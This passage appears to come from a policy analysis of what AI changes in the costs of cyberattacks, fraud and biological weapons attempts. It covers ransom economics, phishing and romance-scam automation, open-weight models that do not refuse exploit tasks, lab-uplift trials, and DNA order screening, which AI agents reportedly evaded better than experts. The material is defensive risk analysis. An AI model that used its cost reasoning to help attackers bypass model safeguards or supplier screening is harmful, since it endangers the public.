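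Ransomware groups can pay others to do this work. According to Murray and colleagues, a group often handles only the intrusion and data theft, while a provider supplies the ransomware, negotiates and launders the payment in return for a share of the ransom. The share is about $20,000 on a $100,000 ransom. Services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency charge another 1% to 3%. These charges far exceed the few hundred dollars of computing that an agent uses in an intrusion, but the attacker owes them only when a victim pays.

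A group that negotiates for itself also spends time on victims who refuse to pay. If each negotiation takes five days at $120 a day, roughly the daily pay of someone earning $30,000 a year, it costs $600. If 30% of victims pay, the group spends $2,000 on negotiation for each ransom it collects.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts whether AI would get more victims to pay ransoms. The experts made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Ransom negotiation was one of the steps on which they disagreed most. Some expected AI to help attackers find more damaging data to threaten victims with, or write more persuasively in English. Others thought that payment depends mostly on company policy and that law enforcement's professional negotiators would be far better than an AI. Experts also noted that a model trained heavily on science and programming may be no better at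 writing, so progress on hacking benchmarks is weak evidence of progress in negotiation.

Demanding a higher ransom may not help attackers either. They already tend to set ransoms according to the size of the company, and a company that can't afford the ransom may close.

The risk of arrest is harder to price. It is a cost of every attempt, because a failed attack can also leave evidence. Suppose each attack adds one in a thousand to the chance of arrest, and the attacker would give up $500,000 to avoid arrest. This adds $500 to the cost of each attack and, at SaferAI's payment rate of 3%, almost $17,000 to the cost of each paid ransom. An attacker who makes up for a low success rate with more attempts also takes this risk more often.

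Police action can also reduce the income from attacks. LockBit, once the most active ransomware provider, had about 190 affiliated groups and individuals before an international operation disrupted it in February 2024. Murray and colleagues report average payments in the United States of about $53,000 between 2020 and May 2023, about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025. The operation may not have caused the whole fall. At a 3% payment rate, a $5,000 ransom brings in an average of $150 per attack, little more than the $120 cost of one day of work.

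### Cheap messages and costly replies

In fraud, most of the work comes after someone replies. A "Nigerian" email promises a share of a fortune in return for help or fees, and Herley observes that each reply requires a long exchange. Many people who reply never send money, so the scammer loses the time spent on them.

Herley's paper gives a condition for when it pays to pursue everyone. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing somebody who doesn't pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable if

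d > C/(G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, the gain from each must be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted pursuit. This is the break-even rule from above, with d as the success rate and G + C as the value of a success.

Herley uses this to explain why scammers tell far-fetched stories. A tale of West African riches puts off almost everyone, but the few who still answer are unusually likely to pay, so the scammer wastes less time. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails actually succeed. The story may instead persist because beginners with little money copy it, while more skilled scammers earn more with other emails.

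If Herley is right, cheap agents would change which people scammers can profitably deceive. Suppose a victim brings in $2,000 and each wasted conversation costs $100 of labour. To break even, the scammer needs at least 4.8% of those who reply to pay. If an agent can hold the conversation for $1, that threshold falls to 0.05%. The scammer could then use a believable story and talk to many more people, including cautious ones.

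#### What a click is worth

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested how well AI writes the first message. They built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a personalised email and recorded whether the person clicked the link in it. The 101 participants, recruited mainly through universities, had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know the study was about phishing.

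| Emails | Clicked the link | Time per email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing (control) | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| Written by AI | 54% | 1 minute |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% | 4.4 minutes |

Heiding and colleagues calculated profits using the time they took to do the tool's research and writing by hand for four people, about 34 minutes each. The tool used roughly four cents of computing per person. Even that is about 2,000 times what Herley's earlier work suggested a mass spam campaign could afford to spend on personalising a message, so the method suits fewer, better targets.

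The click rates are uncertain because each group had only about 25 people. The participants had also told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which made it easier to find the right person online. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, so the study doesn't compare AI with experts who tailor every message.

Heiding and colleagues valued a successful phish at $136. They had no good data on how many clicks lead to a successful theft, so they borrowed rates from legitimate marketing. Their middle estimate of 2.35% makes a click worth about $3.20. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, a click costs about $5.07 with emails by human experts and 26 cents with AI emails, including a cent per email for new internet domains, so only the AI emails make a profit.

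But the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. At the Russian wage, the profit disappears if the follow-up takes more than about half an hour per click. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, it disappears after about three and a half minutes.

The attacker also has to recover the cost of building the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimated this cost at $16,120, for 260 hours of work at $62 an hour. At the Russian wage and the middle conversion rate, an attacker has to email about 10,200 people to break even. The break-even number is about 2,900 at the highest conversion rate they considered and 54,000 at the lowest.

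#### Can agents do the follow-up?

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, a fraud that consists largely of follow-up. Scammers spend weeks or months befriending or courting someone by text before persuading the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages.

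Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff found victims and built trust with them. The remaining 13% handled the fake investments, money laundering, technology and management. Workers who gained a victim's trust had to pass the conversation to a senior colleague.

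The conversational work seems possible to automate. In a week-long experiment, 22 people each exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of which was an AI agent. The participants trusted the agent more, and 46% did what it asked, while 18% did what the human operators asked. Those percentages are only about ten and four people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Complying with a request in a study is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger.

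The interviews showed that these organisations already use language models widely, including for translation. Gressel and colleagues conclude that full automation may be possible, but their experiment covered only trust-building. If agents replaced all the conversational staff in the Myanmar division, about 39 of the 300 people would remain. They could become the new bottleneck if agents delivered victims faster than those workers could take the victims' money.

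The savings might also be smaller than you would expect from the number of jobs replaced, because syndicates don't pay forced labourers a market wage. Syndicates do have to house, feed and guard the labourers, and pay local authorities for protection. Agents would remove much of that expense, along with the need for large compounds that police can raid.

### Paying for access to a model

Developers of closed models can refuse hazardous requests, close accounts and reserve less restricted versions for vetted customers. If a model refuses every attempt at a step, p in the cost formula is zero and no budget is large enough to complete it.

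A closed account is a lockout, and replacing the account can cost far more than the computing.

Attackers can't get some published prices because the models are available only to vetted users. ExploitGym reports a cost of $259 per exploit for GPT-5.5, but only for a version without OpenAI's usual filters.

Refusals matter less in fraud, where a single message often looks harmless. None of the moderation filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged the romance-baiting conversations.

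An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids all three measures. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions, but it never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench.

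SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the benchmark with it. A closed model's developer can also fix weak safeguards after release, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

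Attackers who use an open-weight model to avoid the developer's controls have to accept a less capable model. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the capabilities that ExploitBench measures, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, both of which CAISI tested with some of their safeguards off. For an attacker who can't get past those safeguards, a low success rate is still better than none. The attacker also has to pay for hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with high-end graphics processors.

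### Paying for access to a target

Open-weight models don't make it easier to reach a victim. Criminals can rent or buy access to computers that someone else has already compromised. Galinkin cites a 2018 Deloitte report that put the price at $70 to $400 per thousand machines, depending on the region, or 7 to 40 cents each. Buying access this way suits an attacker who will take any target. The price is a poor guide to the cost of getting into one chosen company, which sellers may not have access to.

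Scammers have to pay for a believable identity. They often set up social media and dating profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100, according to Gressel and colleagues. For that money, the phishing tool could research and write roughly 2,000 emails. If a platform removes the profile after a few conversations, replacing it costs far more than the computing the scammer has used.

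## What changes when an attempt needs materials and a laboratory?

A failed attempt at a physical step uses up materials and often days or weeks of skilled work, so an attacker can't repeat it hundreds of times for the price of the computing alone. Cheaper AI saves little on such a step. AI helps the attacker more if it raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, or if it lets them test ideas in software before trying them in the laboratory.

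### Why computing is a small part of the cost

Suppose each attempt costs $10 in computing and $2,000 in materials, equipment and labour, and 10% of attempts succeed. The full cost formula divides the total cost of an attempt, $2,010, by the success rate, which gives $20,100 per success.

| Change | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,010 | 10% | $20,100 |
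| Free computing | $2,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
| Half the other costs | $1,010 | 10% | $10,100 |
| Twice the success rate | $2,010 | 20% | $10,050 |
| Software test before each physical attempt | $2,044 | 40% | $5,111 |

In the last row, the attacker tests each design in software for $10 and builds only those that pass. The test passes 90% of the designs that would work and 15% of those that wouldn't. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 good ones and 135 bad ones pass, so 40% of the designs that reach the laboratory work. The attacker tests 4.4 designs for each one built, which costs $44. This assumes that attempts fail because of bad designs, since the software test doesn't prevent failures caused by clumsy laboratory work.

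A model that doubled the success rate would lower the cost per success even at $2,000 per attempt, 200 times the original price.

Repetition also takes time. A 90% chance of success requires 22 attempts, which cost about $44,000 and, at two weeks each, take 44 weeks if run one after another. An attacker can run 22 software attempts at once, but running laboratory attempts in parallel requires more benches and more people, any of whom could reveal the project.

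Accidents also raise the cost. If 1% of failed attempts injure someone or expose the project, at a loss of $50,000 each time, they add $4,500 to the cost of each success, compared with only $100 for computing.

Checking a result may require a further experiment, which adds to the cost of every attempt. A program can usually report within seconds that an exploit has failed. Laboratory results are often less clear, and a bad result may mean that either the attempt or the test failed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks and notes that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

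When attempts are this expensive, it is important to learn as much as possible from each failure. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the real records of 20 laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. A laboratory doesn't always make the best decision, so some of the agents' other choices may have been reasonable. The agents' responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it.

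### What 153 novices achieved in eight weeks

The best public evidence on whether AI raises the success rate of physical work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless substitutes. Half the participants had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

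Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, so these percentages measure success over eight weeks, not per attempt.

The trial gives a rough idea of how much labour a success takes. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to about 22,600 hours of work in total, or about 2,500 hours for each of the nine completions. At $15 an hour, each completion cost nearly $38,000 in labour. Computing cost far less. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $14 at $10 per million, while 148 hours of work at $15 an hour cost $2,220.

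AI did seem to help with some of the work. On the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it is possible that AI had no effect or even reduced the chance of success.

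In the example above, a factor of 1.42 would lower the cost per success from $20,100 to about $14,200. The ends of the interval give about $27,200 and $7,700. The conversion is rough because it treats the chance of finishing a task within the trial as the chance of success per attempt.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The result therefore makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

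The study also leaves out part of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to carry a product from one task to the next. However, an attacker could take longer than the study's eight weeks, recruit experienced people or become better at using the models. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

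### Would newer models help more?

The trial's results don't automatically apply to the models of 2026, because some of the failures came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

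One task began with a choice of materials and method, which participants could work out entirely on a computer. In the AI group, only 29 participants used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. By the original count, 56 had requested the right materials, so laboratory skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

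If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Better advice alone would then have doubled the success rate on this task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people overrate inexperience as a protection. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down. They distinguish manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the ability to diagnose a new kind of failure, which takes years. The trial fits this distinction fairly well. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, but very few in either group completed the whole core sequence.

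AI has helped more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports that recent models have improved most on difficult benchmark tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

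People with training may benefit more from AI in the laboratory than novices do, because they can recognise bad advice and already have the manual skills. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully workable, and nobody tried them in a laboratory. Still, the result suggests that AI could help a well-resourced group that already employs specialists more than it helped the novices in the trial.

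Newer trials don't yet settle the question. The AI company Reflection tested its Beam model on novices who had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory project. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither Beam nor the rival model Kimi K3 offers novices meaningful help, but the sample was small and one result was an outlier, so the test could have missed a real benefit. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

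Laboratory trials are slow and expensive for evaluators too. METR (2026) puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks are still a good guide, and thinks the main obstacle is finding capable people to organise them. The $1.9 million paid for a careful study with 153 participants, so it isn't an estimate of an attacker's costs.

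If a future trial found that AI greatly helps novices with laboratory work, the overall danger wouldn't rise in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The increase in risk may be smaller partly because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

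### Can automation make physical attempts cheap?

Machines already make brute force possible in some kinds of laboratory work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that customers order through software. GPT-5 searched for cheaper ways to make a protein without living cells. In six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the protein's production cost fell by 40%. At $2,000 per test, the experiments would have cost more than $72 million.

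This case was unusually favourable because the tests were tiny and nearly identical, and the protein was fluorescent, so a machine could measure the result from the light it gave off. According to R&D World, the project took six months and needed little human intervention. Even with thousands of tests in parallel, each round averaged about a month, and the model got new results to learn from only that often.

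Models can also operate individual machines. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot and used it to join pieces of DNA. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University went further with AutoDNA, a laboratory where agents plan experiments from ordinary written requests and coordinate the equipment. But Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The person requesting an experiment needs less skill because other people have already provided that skill.

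Building such a laboratory may cost an attacker more than it saves. Suppose it costs $1 million and lowers the non-computing costs of an attempt from $2,000 to $200. At a 10% success rate, the attacker saves $18,000 per success and needs 56 successes to recover the investment. Someone who needs only one success would do better to rent time in an existing laboratory, but its operator can then see and refuse the orders.

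Software can replace some physical trials, but a design still needs a final physical test. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. They made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked, or about one in 18, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. A random sequence would have had practically no chance of working, so most of the search had already taken place on a computer.

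Later models may need fewer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five targets in laboratory tests, though specialised models had helped choose which candidates to test. OpenAI is also studying whether models can predict experimental results. Its Bio-Probe test, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Good predictions would raise the success rate in the same way as the software test in the example, but 21 results are too few to measure their accuracy well.

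### What limited Aum Shinrikyo?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s. It released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its biological programme failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs both programmes, partly from interviews with former members.

Lack of money doesn't explain why the biological programme failed, because the cult was wealthy and the same leadership funded the chemical programme, which produced a usable weapon. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the biological programme the most extensive by any non-state group discovered so far and concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult.

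Skill is a better explanation. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said when presenting the report that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). If the people doing the work can't tell why an attempt failed, they may repeat the same mistake, and further attempts will add very little to their chance of success.

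Danzig and colleagues also found that the cult's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund the programmes but distorted how it developed and assessed them. Members of a group like this have reasons not to report bad news to their leaders, so the group may not find out that its success rate is close to zero.

An AI model might have helped Aum diagnose its failures, though it couldn't have made the cult's leaders listen. The history also suggests that a high expected cost does little to deter a rich and committed group. But there are very few comparable cases, so Aum's experience is a poor basis for estimating how often such groups would fail.

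### Controls on materials as a cost

Attackers pay for access to controlled materials as well as for the materials themselves. If controls add $500 to every attempt, for instance because the attacker must set up a convincing business, the expected cost of a success rises by $5,000 at a 10% success rate and by $50,000 at 1%. Controls therefore hinder attackers most when they rely on repeated attempts.

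Suppliers can also screen orders, which may end the project altogether. Suppose each attempt needs a new order and 5% of orders lead to an investigation that stops the attacker. The chance of eventual success is then as follows:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 79% |

Screening becomes less effective as AI raises the success rate, because the attacker places fewer orders before succeeding, and when one order supplies many attempts, because the supplier has only one chance to notice. Screeners can also miss a dangerous order, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert in a test of evading screening.

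Governments are tightening some of these controls. In late 2026, the United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew what Science called tempered praise from biosecurity experts (Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*). According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining access limits with screening, misuse detection, deterrence and response.

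Physical work gives defenders several places to apply such controls. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that someone must turn a digital design into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it in a laboratory. If independent controls at these three stages each stopped 20% of the attackers who reached them, about half would get through all three.
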